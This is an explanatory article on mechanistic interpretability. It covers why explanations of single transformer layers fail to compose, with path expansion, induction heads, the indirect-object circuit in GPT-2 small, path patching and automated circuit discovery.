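# Why explaining one layer does not add up to explaining a deep network

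## What it means to explain a layer, and what can go wrong when layers are stacked

A neural network is a series of arithmetic operations grouped into layers, each of which works on numbers that earlier layers produced. The network's parameters, the numbers that determine what each operation does, are set by training rather than chosen individually by a programmer. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained network computes its outputs. Researchers in the field can often break a single layer into parts they understand. But the networks people care about are deep, meaning they have many layers (GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96), and researchers have not so far been able to combine explanations of single layers into an explanation of any such network.

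*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach some other practical goal such as better control. It divides the work into three steps: break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what the parts do and how they interact, and test the hypotheses. Monitoring a model for one kind of behaviour may require understanding only a few of its parts, whereas predicting its behaviour on arbitrary inputs requires understanding something close to the whole network. The field is still well short of such prediction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, begins its list of limitations by noting that mechanistic explanations are often incomplete and can scale poorly.

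### The parts of a transformer

Most large language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each position into a score for every possible next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the layers in between as communicating through a shared channel, the residual stream. At each position, the residual stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers so far have added to it. The stream does no processing itself. Each layer reads from it by taking weighted sums of its numbers, then adds a result back in, so layer 3 can add information that only layer 40 uses.

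The attention half of a transformer layer contains several heads, which work in parallel and move information from one token position to another. Each head has a QK part ("query" and "key"), which determines which earlier positions the head draws on, and an OV part ("output" and "value"), which determines what it copies from them. Elhage and colleagues studied small models in which some heads specialise in names split into several tokens. When the current token is "R", the QK part picks out an earlier "Ralph", and the OV part raises the score of "alph" as the next token.

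The other half is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately. It takes many weighted sums of the stream's numbers, passes each sum through a nonlinear function that roughly keeps large positive values and suppresses negative ones, and adds a weighted combination of the results back to the stream. Each weighted sum, together with its nonlinear function, is called a neuron. MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters and are the harder half to explain. Elhage and colleagues left them out of the models they analysed, and called this a major weakness of the work.

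### Features, circuits and faithfulness

A neuron is easiest to interpret when it stands for one thing. Barez and colleagues give the ideal case of a neuron that is strongly active on the word "blue", is near zero otherwise, and shifts the model's output toward or away from blue-related concepts when a researcher changes its value. Many neurons respond instead to several apparently unrelated things, so researchers look for features. Activations are the numbers a network computes on a particular input, and a feature is a direction (or sometimes a single unit) in those activations that stands for a recognisable property. For example, a direction along which the residual stream moves whenever the text is in French would be a feature.

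The usual explanation for why single neurons respond to unrelated features is superposition, which means storing more features than there are dimensions. For example, three features can share a two-dimensional vector if their directions are 120 degrees apart. Reading one feature then also picks up some of the other two, but this does little harm if the three are rarely active together. Superposition is useful in transformers because the residual stream has far fewer dimensions than the number of neurons it connects. Elhage and colleagues calculate that, halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in the earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one, as do the neurons in the later layers.

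A decomposition rewrites a layer or a network as a sum or composition of simpler parts. Some decompositions are exact. For example, the output of an attention layer is the sum of the outputs of its heads. Decompositions meant to undo superposition are mostly learned and approximate. A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that researchers train to rebuild a layer's activations from a few directions at a time, out of a very long list. A transcoder instead predicts an MLP's output from its input, using a wide set of units of which only a few are active at once.

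A circuit is a small subgraph of a network that a researcher claims carries out a particular behaviour. For example, some neurons in an image classifier detect short pieces of curve and excite one another when the pieces line up. Together, these neurons form a circuit for detecting longer curves.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes the steps the network itself takes. Suppose a program returns 12 for 3 × 4 by looking the answer up in a table. The explanation "it adds 4 three times" predicts the output correctly but is unfaithful. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use a substitute model whose outputs match the original's exactly on a given prompt. They disturb both models and compare the responses, because matching outputs do not guarantee that the two use the same mechanisms. Researchers who study circuits often use "faithfulness" in a weaker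 sense, for how closely a circuit reproduces the full network's behaviour, and in that sense the addition explanation would count as faithful.

### Three obstacles to stacking

Even if each layer of a network has a good explanation, three separate things can go wrong when someone combines the explanations.

For one layer, a list of the parts and what each does is nearly a complete explanation. With two layers, any part of the later one may respond to any part of the earlier one, and with more layers, the number of chains of parts to consider can grow exponentially with depth. Ameisen and colleagues report that a graph of which features influenced which others can reach millions of connections on a single short prompt before they prune it. Because the network is nonlinear, features can also have joint effects that a list of what each does alone will not contain. For example, two features may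 each be too weak to switch on a neuron in a later MLP and yet switch it on together.

Learned decompositions leave out a substantial amount, and the resulting errors pass from layer to layer. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which inserting a sparse dictionary of 16 million features into GPT-4 raised its prediction loss to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. They also cite evidence that much of the error is predictable from the activations themselves, so it can't be expected to average out as random noise might. When one layer's explanation is slightly wrong, the next layer's explanation starts from inputs that the real layer never received. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, found that replacing one MLP of a four-layer language model with a transcoder increased loss by 0.13 to 0.19, and replacing all four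 increased it by 0.56 to 0.99. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, saw a similar decline in performance after replacing successive transformer blocks with linear approximations, and attributes it both to accumulating error and to the shift in what later blocks receive.

The remaining obstacle is that an explanation of one layer may leave out parts that later layers depend on. Someone who studies a layer in isolation has to judge a part's importance by what is visible in that layer, usually by how much of the layer's activity the part accounts for.

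### A discarded component

A small two-layer network can show how inherited error differs from misjudged importance. Suppose layer one outputs the pair (10, 0.1), and an explanation of that layer keeps the first number and drops the second. Measured by squared size, the explanation looks excellent because it preserves 100 out of 100.01, or 99.99%. Layer two then computes 0.01 times the first number plus 10 times the second.

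The true output is 0.01 × 10 + 10 × 0.1 = 1.1. The explanation replaces the second number with 0, so it predicts 0.1, which is about 91% too low.

The error comes from which number the explanation keeps. If it had kept only the second number, it would have discarded 99.99% of layer one's squared output and predicted 1.0, which is off by 9%. We can't tell which number to keep from layer one alone, because the choice depends on layer two's weights. If those weights were swapped, with 10 on the first number and 0.01 on the second, the true output would be 100.001, and the original explanation's prediction of 100 would be almost exactly right.

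The next layer also amplifies errors, which would be a problem even if the explanation kept the right parts. If it kept both numbers but recorded the second as 0.11, the prediction would be 1.2 instead of 1.1, so an error of 0.01 would grow to 0.1 in one step. A third layer that also multiplied by ten would increase the error to 1. Whether later layers amplify or shrink an error depends on their weights.

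Real models contain versions of the pair (10, 0.1). Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, examined the final residual stream of GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions. Two directions carry 90% of the variance, meaning the variation of the activations around their average. Removing the variation along those two did not worsen the model's predictions on the test passage. Keeping only the 32 directions with the most variance, which together hold 99% of it, raised perplexity from 29.3 to 269. (Perplexity measures prediction error; it is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the model as uncertain.) The second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because keeping only 32 directions chosen by their effect on the output also gave a perplexity of 236. GPT-2 needs hundreds of directions however they are chosen. A more direct test was to push the activations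 by a fixed small amount and measure the change in the model's predictions. Pushes along the eight highest-variance directions changed the predictions about a fifth as much as pushes along random ones.

The mismatch is not universal. In the final layers of the Pythia and Qwen models that Quemy tested, ranking directions by variance and by effect on the output gave similar results. There is also no simple rule to replace ranking by variance. In the middle of GPT-2, directions chosen for their immediate effect on the output did worse than directions chosen for variance, because the next several layers use the stream at that point. What a layer's explanation must keep therefore depends on what comes after that layer.

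Learned features have the same weakness, because they are usually trained to minimise squared reconstruction error, which rewards directions according to their variance (*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, 2026). In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) compared ordinary sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 small with ones they trained to preserve the model's final output. For almost the same increase in prediction loss, the ordinary autoencoders needed an average of 69 active features per token, while the output-trained ones needed 28. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that transcoders' reconstruction error can fall without their predictions matching the original model's any better, so some of what transcoders capture has no bearing on behaviour.

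Training on the final output might address this problem, but it risks making the explanation less faithful to the network's own computation. Braun and colleagues found that autoencoders trained this way reproduced the activations of later layers much less accurately than ordinary ones did, which suggests that the model might be reaching the same output through different computations. Adding a penalty for errors in the later activations corrected the mismatch, with 37 features active per token.

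### Computing a sum and describing it

The growth in interactions need not make a deep network hard to compute. For example, the product (a₁ + b₁)(a₂ + b₂)…(a₅₀ + b₅₀) expands into 2⁵⁰ terms, more than a thousand trillion, one for each way of choosing an a or a b from every bracket. But adding within each bracket first and then multiplying the results takes only fifty additions and forty-nine multiplications. A deep network saves computation in the same way, by working through its layers without ever listing the combinations.

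The sum has a short description only if few terms matter or if many of them follow a common rule. If every a is 1 and every b is 0.001, the product is about 1.0512. The term made only of a's and the fifty terms with exactly one b already add up to 1.05, so the other terms contribute very little. If the a's and b's are irregular numbers of similar size, no list short enough for a person to read covers a noticeable share of the total. The bracketed form is short, but it corresponds to the unexplained network and does not show which combinations contribute most to the result.

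Elhage and colleagues write that running a transformer in fully multiplied-out form would be "horribly slow", and exponentially worse with depth. But they can measure the combined contribution of all chains of a given length by running the ordinary model several times with stored activations. If the total is negligible, they can ignore those chains without examining any of them. If it is large, the measurement doesn't show what the chains do.

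### Four tests of an end-to-end account

Elhage and colleagues named their aim an "end-to-end mechanistic account". For an explanation to deserve that name in a deep network, it should pass four tests:

1. It runs from input to output, with no unexplained layer or component in between.
2. It holds over a stated range of inputs. Barez and colleagues note that most current methods for finding circuits explain how a model produced one specific token, which is a very narrow range.
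3. It is faithful: the steps it describes are steps the network takes, so it also predicts what happens when someone interferes with them.
4. It is short enough to use.

Any one of these tests is easy to pass if the others are ignored. A printout of the network's parameters runs from input to output, covers every possible input and is perfectly faithful, but it explains nothing. Explaining even a one-layer transformer without MLPs runs into a similar problem. Elhage and colleagues rewrote such a model as tables that relate tokens directly to tokens. This left nothing mysterious about the algorithm, but a single table for one head has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare the result to understanding a giant linear regression or a large database, which contains far too much for anyone to hold in mind.

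Shortening a description tends to make it less faithful. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the parts of a network that look inactive on a given input are often slightly involved, and that certain rare combinations of them can change the output. They call a description that leaves these parts out mostly faithful, and they think the saving in length is usually worth the loss. That tradeoff is reasonable for one layer or one prompt, but whether it stays reasonable over many layers depends on what the later layers do with the part left out.

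## A two-layer attention-only transformer written as a sum of paths

In a small enough transformer, one can write down every path from input to output and see what each one contributes. Elhage and colleagues did this for one- and two-layer models with attention heads and no MLPs. They also left out bias terms (constants that a layer adds whatever its input) and layer normalization, which rescales the residual stream each time a layer reads it. The simplified model is a product of layers, and their method, path expansion, multiplies this product out into a sum in which each term is one path.

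### One layer

A transformer with no layers has two matrices. The embedding, E, turns each token into a vector, and the unembedding, U, converts that vector into next-token scores. Their product, UE, is a table with an entry for each pair of tokens. The scores depend only on the current token, so training pushes this table toward how often one token follows another, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

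Let h stand for what one head does: it averages the vectors at the current and earlier positions, using a set of weights called its attention pattern, and multiplies the result by its OV matrix. Because an attention layer adds its heads' outputs to the stream, it multiplies the stream by (1 + Σh), where 1 means "leave unchanged" and Σ means a sum over the heads. Expanding the bracket gives

U(1 + Σh)E = UE + ΣUhE

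With 12 heads, the sum has 13 terms. UE is the direct path, which bypasses the layer, and each UhE is a path through one head. A head's path can also be written as a table of token pairs. Each entry is the amount by which a token the head attends to raises or lowers the score of one possible next token.

This algebra treats the attention patterns as fixed numbers, although they change with the text. To justify this, Elhage and colleagues imagine running the model twice on the same text. The first run records the attention patterns, and the second reuses them instead of computing new ones. In the second run, the output scores are a linear function of the tokens, so the sum is exact. The patterns must still be explained, and in a one-layer model this requires one more table per head. The head's QK part gives each pair of tokens a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights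 that add up to 1.

A head therefore affects triples of tokens: an earlier token, the current one and the next one. The QK table links the earlier token to the current one, and the OV table links the earlier token to the next one, but no table links all three. So a head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this kind in their models' heads. These errors are good evidence for the account, because it explains behaviour that would look senseless from the model's outputs alone.

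The account is still the giant regression or database described earlier, and Elhage and colleagues hoped someone would find a good way to summarise its tables. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) tried deleting the entries that do not matter. Their one-layer model also had an MLP, which they replaced with a transcoder. Multiplying out every connection between tokens, positions, features and output scores turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million "virtual weights".

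Some of those weights were noise. The largest direct connection from the token "IN" was to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Turner and colleagues attribute such weights to superposition: the connections share a stream with only 256 dimensions, so the model can't set each one separately. Deleting the 70% of weights with the least effect on the output raised the prediction loss, originally around 3.3, by only about 0.01, and deleting 85% raised it by less than 0.1. But keeping only 1%, roughly the size of the original model, badly damaged performance. In a random sample, nearly half of the weights helped prediction on average. That leaves tens of millions of weights to interpret in a one-layer model, and Turner and colleagues suspect that real progress requires a different set of basic units rather than a better way to filter these weights.

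### Two layers and three kinds of composition

Adding a second layer, with heads g, adds a second bracket:

U(1 + Σg)(1 + Σh)E = UE + ΣUhE + ΣUgE + ΣΣUghE

With 12 heads in each layer, the sum has 1 + 12 + 12 + 144 = 169 terms. The first 25 are of kinds also found in a one-layer model. In the other 144, a second-layer head copies information that a first-layer head has already moved. Elhage and colleagues call this V-composition, after the value vectors that heads copy, and they call each such pair of heads a virtual attention head. Like a single head, the pair has an attention pattern and an OV matrix. Its pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns, and its OV matrix is the product of their OV matrices. For example, if both heads copy from the previous token, the virtual head copies from the token two back.

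First-layer heads can also change where a second-layer head attends. An attention score compares a query, computed at the current position, with a key, computed at the position the head might attend to. A first-layer head's output can alter the query (Q-composition) or the key (K-composition). Both are computed from the stream after layer one, so each has 13 sources, the token itself and the 12 first-layer heads. Multiplying out the score therefore gives 13 × 13 = 169 terms for every second-layer head, compared with a single table for a first-layer head.

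V-composition produces another head, which an analyst can study with the same tables as before. Q- and K-composition do not reduce to a head in this way, because they make the attention pattern depend on context. Freezing the attention pattern hides that dependence.

### The induction head

In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues took apart, composition served mainly to build induction heads, which continue a sequence that has appeared earlier in the text. Suppose a passage mentions the Dursleys, and the model splits the name into "D", "urs" and "ley". When "D" comes up a second time, "urs" is a good prediction. The model arrives at it in three steps:

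1. In layer one, a head that draws mainly on the previous token operates at every position. At the first "urs", it adds a vector to the stream that records that the preceding token was "D".
2. In layer two, the induction head computes a query from the second "D". The key at the first "urs" includes the record of the preceding "D", so query and key match and the pair gets a high score.
3. The induction head's OV part copies the token at that position, which raises the score of "urs" as the next token.

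The induction head's attention score is a sum of 169 terms. The term that produces this behavior pairs the current token on the query side with the previous-token head's output on the key side. If the current token has not occurred before, the induction head attends to a special marker at the start of the text and adds almost nothing.

A one-layer model can copy too, but its heads have to rely on learned statistics about which tokens plausibly follow which, while an induction head needs only the repetition. Elhage and colleagues tested this with a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary statistics are no help, and the induction heads still attended to the right positions. They also multiplied out the matrices to check whether each head's key matching pairs tokens with themselves and whether its OV part copies them. All the induction heads scored near the maximum on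 both counts, as measured by the share of positive eigenvalues. They concede that this measure is an imperfect test of copying.

Describing each layer separately would miss this mechanism. The previous-token head moves information one place to the right, but nothing in layer one shows how layer two uses it. The induction head's own table of token pairs, with layer one left out, doesn't contain the match. A plot of the induction head's attention pattern shows that it draws on tokens that followed earlier copies of the current one, but not how it finds them. The importance of the previous-token head, like that of the small second number in the pair (10, 0.1), depends on what the next layer reads.

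Elhage and colleagues later corrected part of this account. They had measured how strongly each pair of heads composes by comparing the size of the product of the heads' matrices with the sizes of the individual matrices. Their diagram showed only one first-layer head with a significant influence on layer two, through K-composition. Because of a bug, their software had multiplied the matrices in the wrong arrangement, and the resulting quantity happened to respond strongly to induction heads while filtering out other kinds of composition. The corrected diagram shows more composition overall. In particular, two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that draws on the last several tokens. The correction does not change the role of the previous-token head.

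### How the number of paths grows

With H heads in each of L layers, a path goes through either one of the H heads or none at each layer, so there are (1 + H)^L paths. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 144 heads but 13^12 paths, about 2.3 × 10^13. Short paths are a tiny minority of these. There are 9,504 virtual heads made of two heads and 380,160 made of three, while more than three quarters of all paths go through a head in at least 11 of the 12 layers.

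Attention scores have even more terms, because each term pairs a path to the query with a path to the key, which squares the count. For a head in the twelfth layer, 13^11 paths lead to each side, giving about 3.2 × 10^24 pairs. Most of these pairs may not matter. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) reports that attention scores in GPT-2 typically break down into a few terms in a suitable basis, and uses this to trace which heads influence which others on one narrow task.

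### Measuring paths without listing them

The procedure that Elhage and colleagues use to measure all paths through a given number of heads together goes as follows:

1. Run the model normally and save every attention pattern.
2. Run it again with those patterns. Save each head's output, but add zero to the stream in its place. The final stream then contains only the direct path. Record the loss.
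3. Run it again with the same patterns. Save each head's new output, but add the output saved in the previous run. Record the loss, and repeat this step as often as needed.

A network that operates on single numbers shows why this works. Let the input be 1, and let each layer have one head, which multiplies its input by 0.5 in layer one and by 0.2 in layer two. The full output is (1 + 0.5)(1 + 0.2) = 1.8, and the four paths contribute 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The run that replaces the heads' outputs with zero gives 1. Both heads receive 1 in that run, so their saved values are 0.5 and 0.2. The next run adds these values to the input and gives 1.7, the sum of all paths through at most one head. The second head now receives 1.5, so its new saved value is 0.3. The last run adds 0.5 and 0.3 to the input and gives 1.8. The increase of 0.1 is the contribution of the path through both heads.

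Each extra run includes paths that pass through one more head, and the drop in loss from the previous run measures what those longer paths add. A 12-layer model would need 14 runs, even with trillions of paths.

In the two-layer model, paths through two heads reduced the loss only slightly. Most of the reduction beyond the direct path came from paths through single heads, and Elhage and colleagues concluded that the second-layer heads were most worth studying. This result does not depend on the faulty diagram. But it covers only V-composition, because the procedure freezes the attention patterns, which already contain the effects of Q- and K-composition. An induction head therefore counts as a path through one head, even though it can't work without another head in the layer below. Elhage and colleagues note that a variant of the procedure could isolate Q- or K-composition.

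### Why MLPs stop the expansion

Path expansion relies on the rule f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b), which holds for a head with a frozen attention pattern but fails for an MLP. If a neuron outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 1, and 0 otherwise, then two paths that each contribute 0.7 produce 0.4 together, but either one alone produces 0. The 0.4 comes from neither path alone, so the output is no longer a sum over paths.

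Elhage and colleagues can still expand everything before the first MLP and everything after the last one, where each neuron has a simple linear effect on the output, but they can't do this from one MLP to the next. Bilinear layers, whose outputs are polynomials, do allow such an expansion, and the three-layer image classifier in a later section uses this. Layer normalization causes a milder problem. It multiplies each path by a factor that depends on the text, so paths through different sets of layers are hard to compare.

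One way to recover a sum is to approximate the network near a particular input. *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (2026) replaces a layer's attention and MLP halves with linear maps A and M that match their behaviour for small changes to that input. A small change v then becomes (1 + M)(1 + A)v = v + Av + Mv + MAv, with separate terms for bypassing the layer, using attention only, using the MLP only, and using both. These terms may be wrong away from that input. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, generalise the idea with a relative of the Taylor series, which approximates a function by a polynomial. Their method needs no data, and they used it to extract statistics about short token sequences directly from a language model.

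In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) obtain a sum that is exact apart from small numerical errors. They choose a baseline input, such as a black image, and move in a straight line from it to the real input. A path's contribution is the product of the derivatives along its links, averaged over this line and multiplied by the change in the input. The contributions of all the paths add up to the difference between the network's outputs on the two inputs, but they depend on the baseline as well as on the real input.

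Liu and colleagues can also find the strongest paths without examining the rest. Their algorithm builds paths one unit at a time. For each partial path, it computes an upper limit on how much any completion could contribute, and it always extends the one with the highest limit. Once a finished path contributes more than every remaining limit, no unexamined path can contribute more. The algorithm handled a 12-layer network with about 10^28 paths on a laptop, but that network was an MLP for small images and far simpler than a language model.

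Their results also show that strong paths can add up to a small total. In a three-layer classifier of handwritten digits, they picked a neuron that was often active on images of a 3 but had almost no net effect on the score for "3". Its 16,384 onward paths included strong positive and negative ones that nearly cancelled. In ViT-B/16, an image transformer, they chose pairs of layers and compared paths that use a head in both layers with paths that bypass the heads in one or both. The paths through two heads contributed little in total, partly because positive and negative contributions of similar size cancelled, and the balance varied between images of the same class. So a small total for paths of some length in the procedure of Elhage and colleagues justifies ignoring those paths when predicting the average loss, but it doesn't show that each path is weak or that the paths will cancel on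 every input.

### How much long paths matter in larger models

Elhage and colleagues speculated that virtual heads would matter more in larger models. Later measurements on larger models include the MLPs, so they cover the dependence between whole layers rather than the contributions of individual paths.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B and measured how much the outputs of later layers changed, mostly on ten mathematics word problems. Skipping a layer in the first half often changed those outputs a lot. Skipping one in the second half changed them little but hurt the model's predictions about as much, so the second-half layers appear to adjust the prediction largely independently of one another. Csordás and colleagues also expected questions that need more reasoning steps to involve deeper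 layers, but found no sign of this.

If layers in the second half of a network never used each other's outputs, the sum would have far fewer terms. In the example with 12 layers of 12 heads, a path could take any route through the first six layers and then pass through at most one of the remaining 72 heads. That gives 13^6 × 73, or about 350 million, paths instead of 23 trillion, which is still far too many to read, and the number grows with the model. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found that the share of layers that build on one another stays roughly constant as models get larger, so larger models have more of these layers. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) also concludes that most layers in language models do not build successively more abstract representations.

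In *Functional Depth Is Learned*, Kim and Lim (2026) look for effects that appear only when several adjacent layers act together. For two layers, they run four versions of that part of the network (both layers, the first only, the second only, and neither) and compute both − first − second + neither. In the single-number network above, this is 1.8 − 1.5 − 1.2 + 1 = 0.1, which is exactly the contribution of the path through both heads. In a real network, the result also includes changes in attention patterns and joint effects inside MLPs. For k layers, the method uses 2^k versions.

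They applied it to seven models with between 410 million and 7 billion parameters. At the start of training, or in the earliest version available, the joint effect shrank by about half with each added layer. The ratio of its size to the size of the last layer's output averaged 0.30 to 0.43 for pairs of layers and 0.02 to 0.07 for groups of six. In the finished models, this ratio averaged 0.52 to 0.80 for pairs and 0.37 to 1.40 for groups of six, so joint effects were not negligible for any group size up to six layers.

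The joint effects also influenced predictions. Removing the three-layer effect from Pythia-6.9B multiplied its perplexity by 809, while removing a random vector of the same size only doubled it. The gap was much smaller in Amber-7B, with factors of 1.8 and 1.05, but removing the joint effect raised perplexity more than removing a random vector in every model and for every group size. The size of the removed vector therefore can't explain the difference on its own. However, skipping layers gives later layers inputs they never receive in normal operation, and their response to those inputs may account for some of the measured effect.

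These findings only partly match the independent second half that Csordás and colleagues describe. In Pythia-410M, the only model for which Kim and Lim map the effects by depth, the effects are strongest among fairly early layers, which is consistent with that description. But the averages across all depths are high enough to suggest that later layers interact too. The two groups studied different models and used different measures, so the disagreement is hard to settle. Kim and Lim also tested only adjacent layers, whereas Csordás and colleagues found pairs that interact directly across many layers, in patterns that resemble induction heads. The number of partial runs needed to test a group doubles with each added layer, from 64 for six layers to 4,096 for twelve.

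## Circuits for single tasks in GPT-2 small

A researcher who wants to explain only one behaviour can ignore every path that does not affect it. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it has the trillions of paths counted earlier for a model of that shape. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how the model completes one kind of sentence to 26 of its 144 heads. This circuit became a standard test case, and later studies of it have exposed several weaknesses in the approach.

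### The circuit for indirect objects

The task is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured performance by the logit difference, the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the repeated one. Across 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name scored higher in 99.3% of them.

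A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that occurs twice, and giving the one that remains. The circuit does something similar:

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and add a record of its position to the residual stream. Induction heads, which rely on previous-token heads as in the two-layer model, supply the same information by another route.
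2. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") copy this record from the second "John". Their output alters the queries of the name mover heads and steers their attention away from "John".
3. The name mover heads, also at "to", attend mainly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

The longest chain runs from a previous-token head through an induction head and an S-inhibition head to a name mover. These four classes and the duplicate token heads make up 16 of the circuit's 26 heads. Two more are negative name movers, which lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong. The remaining eight are backup name movers, which take over when the regular name movers are missing.

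Wang and colleagues tested most of these roles separately. For instance, they passed names through each name mover's OV matrix and found the same name among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also found that the S-inhibition heads mostly carry information about position, and less about the name itself. Reversing the position information in these heads' output changed the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model favoured the wrong name. Randomising the name while keeping the position lowered the difference only to 2.45.

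### Path patching

Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backward from the output, looking at each stage for earlier heads that feed the ones they had already identified. Simply removing a head doesn't settle this, because the removal affects everything downstream. They introduced path patching, which changes one head's output but lets the change reach only a chosen receiver. To test whether a head affects the name movers' queries, for example, they proceeded as follows:

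1. Run the model on an IOI sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". The copy has the same grammar but no single correct answer. Save the activations from both runs.
2. Run the original sentence again, but give the head under test its output from the copy. Hold all other heads at their original outputs and let the MLPs recompute. Save the queries that the name movers would compute from this stream.
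3. Run the original sentence once more, changing only the name movers' queries to the saved values. Let everything after them recompute.
4. Record how far the logit difference falls, and average over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

Each stage of the search takes at most 144 such tests, one per head, instead of one per path. It needs fewer tests because it treats everything between the head and the receiver, including any MLPs along the way, as a single connection. Path patching therefore shows that a connection matters but not what the MLPs on it do.

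### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues ran the circuit on its own using mean ablation, which replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average output on the three-name sentences. The circuit's logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so it recovered 87% of the performance. This measures faithfulness in the weaker sense, since it compares only outputs.

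A circuit can pass this test and still be incomplete. If a model contains two copies of a mechanism and either one is enough, a circuit that includes only one copy will reproduce the behaviour perfectly. Wang and colleagues therefore added a completeness test, which checks whether the circuit and the full model still perform alike after the same heads are removed from both. The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only a sample. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads produced small discrepancies. A search that kept adding whichever head most widened the gap found much larger ones, up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The subsets it found mixed several classes of heads, and the researchers could not interpret them.

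The third test, minimality, checks that the circuit contains no unnecessary heads. For each head, Wang and colleagues looked for a set of other heads to remove so that removing this head as well would change the logit difference. Every head passed, though for some the change was only about 1% of the original logit difference.

A simpler circuit, with no backup or negative heads, scored better on faithfulness than the 26-head circuit, coming within 0.1 of the full model. But it failed the completeness test more easily, even on random subsets, so choosing by faithfulness alone would have meant picking the less complete explanation.

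All of these tests leave the MLPs in place. Removing any single MLP after the first has little effect, but removing all of them lowers the logit difference to −1.1. Wang and colleagues do not explain what these MLPs contribute, so the circuit fails the first test of an end-to-end account, which is that every component in between must be explained.

A circuit for one task also covers a negligible share of what GPT-2 small predicts in ordinary text. The 87% refers only to the gap between two scores at one position, in sentences from 15 templates. Even in those sentences, the model gives the correct name an average probability of only 49%, and the circuit is not meant to explain how the model divides the rest among other tokens.

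### Automating the search

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search for connections. They concentrated on single tasks because they considered it intractable to reverse-engineer a language model's behaviour on all its training inputs. Their algorithm, ACDC, treats the model as a graph whose nodes are heads and MLPs and whose edges are the connections between them. It starts at the output and works back toward the input. For each edge, it

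1. replaces what the edge carries with the value from a corrupted prompt, on which the task does not arise;
2. measures how much further the model's predicted probabilities move from the original ones;
3. deletes the edge permanently if the change is below a chosen threshold, and otherwise restores it.

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on the Greater-Than task, for which Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, had already found a circuit by hand. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small favours two-digit endings above 32, and its last MLPs produce much of this preference by raising the scores of later years. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges, or 0.2%. All 68 were in the hand-made circuit and included all five of its component types. They made up about a quarter of the 262 edges in the version of that circuit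 used for comparison.

On IOI, one ACDC run recovered nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues reported, but no negative name movers. A lower threshold added negative name movers, along with several heads that Wang and colleagues had not reported. The results also depended heavily on the performance measure and the choice of corrupted prompts. Conmy and colleagues note that the hand-made circuits probably contain unnecessary edges and lack important ones, so it is hard to say which circuit is wrong when ACDC and a human disagree.

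### Why the effects of single heads do not add up

The three name movers contribute more directly to the correct answer than any other heads. But when Wang and colleagues removed all three, the logit difference fell by only 5%. The backup heads took over, and one negative name mover even began to push the output towards the correct name.

Redundancy between heads can distort measurements of their importance. Suppose two heads are active, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is active and 0 otherwise. Removing either head alone changes nothing, so each has a measured effect of 0, but removing both has an effect of 1. Conmy and colleagues found that in this case ACDC deletes the first head it tests and keeps the second, so the resulting circuit doesn't show the redundancy.

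In GPT-2 small, one-at-a-time measurements can even reverse the apparent order of importance. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) patched the name movers as a group and found an effect of 0.14, compared with 0.74 for the backups. When they also held downstream components at their original values so they could not compensate, the effect was 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

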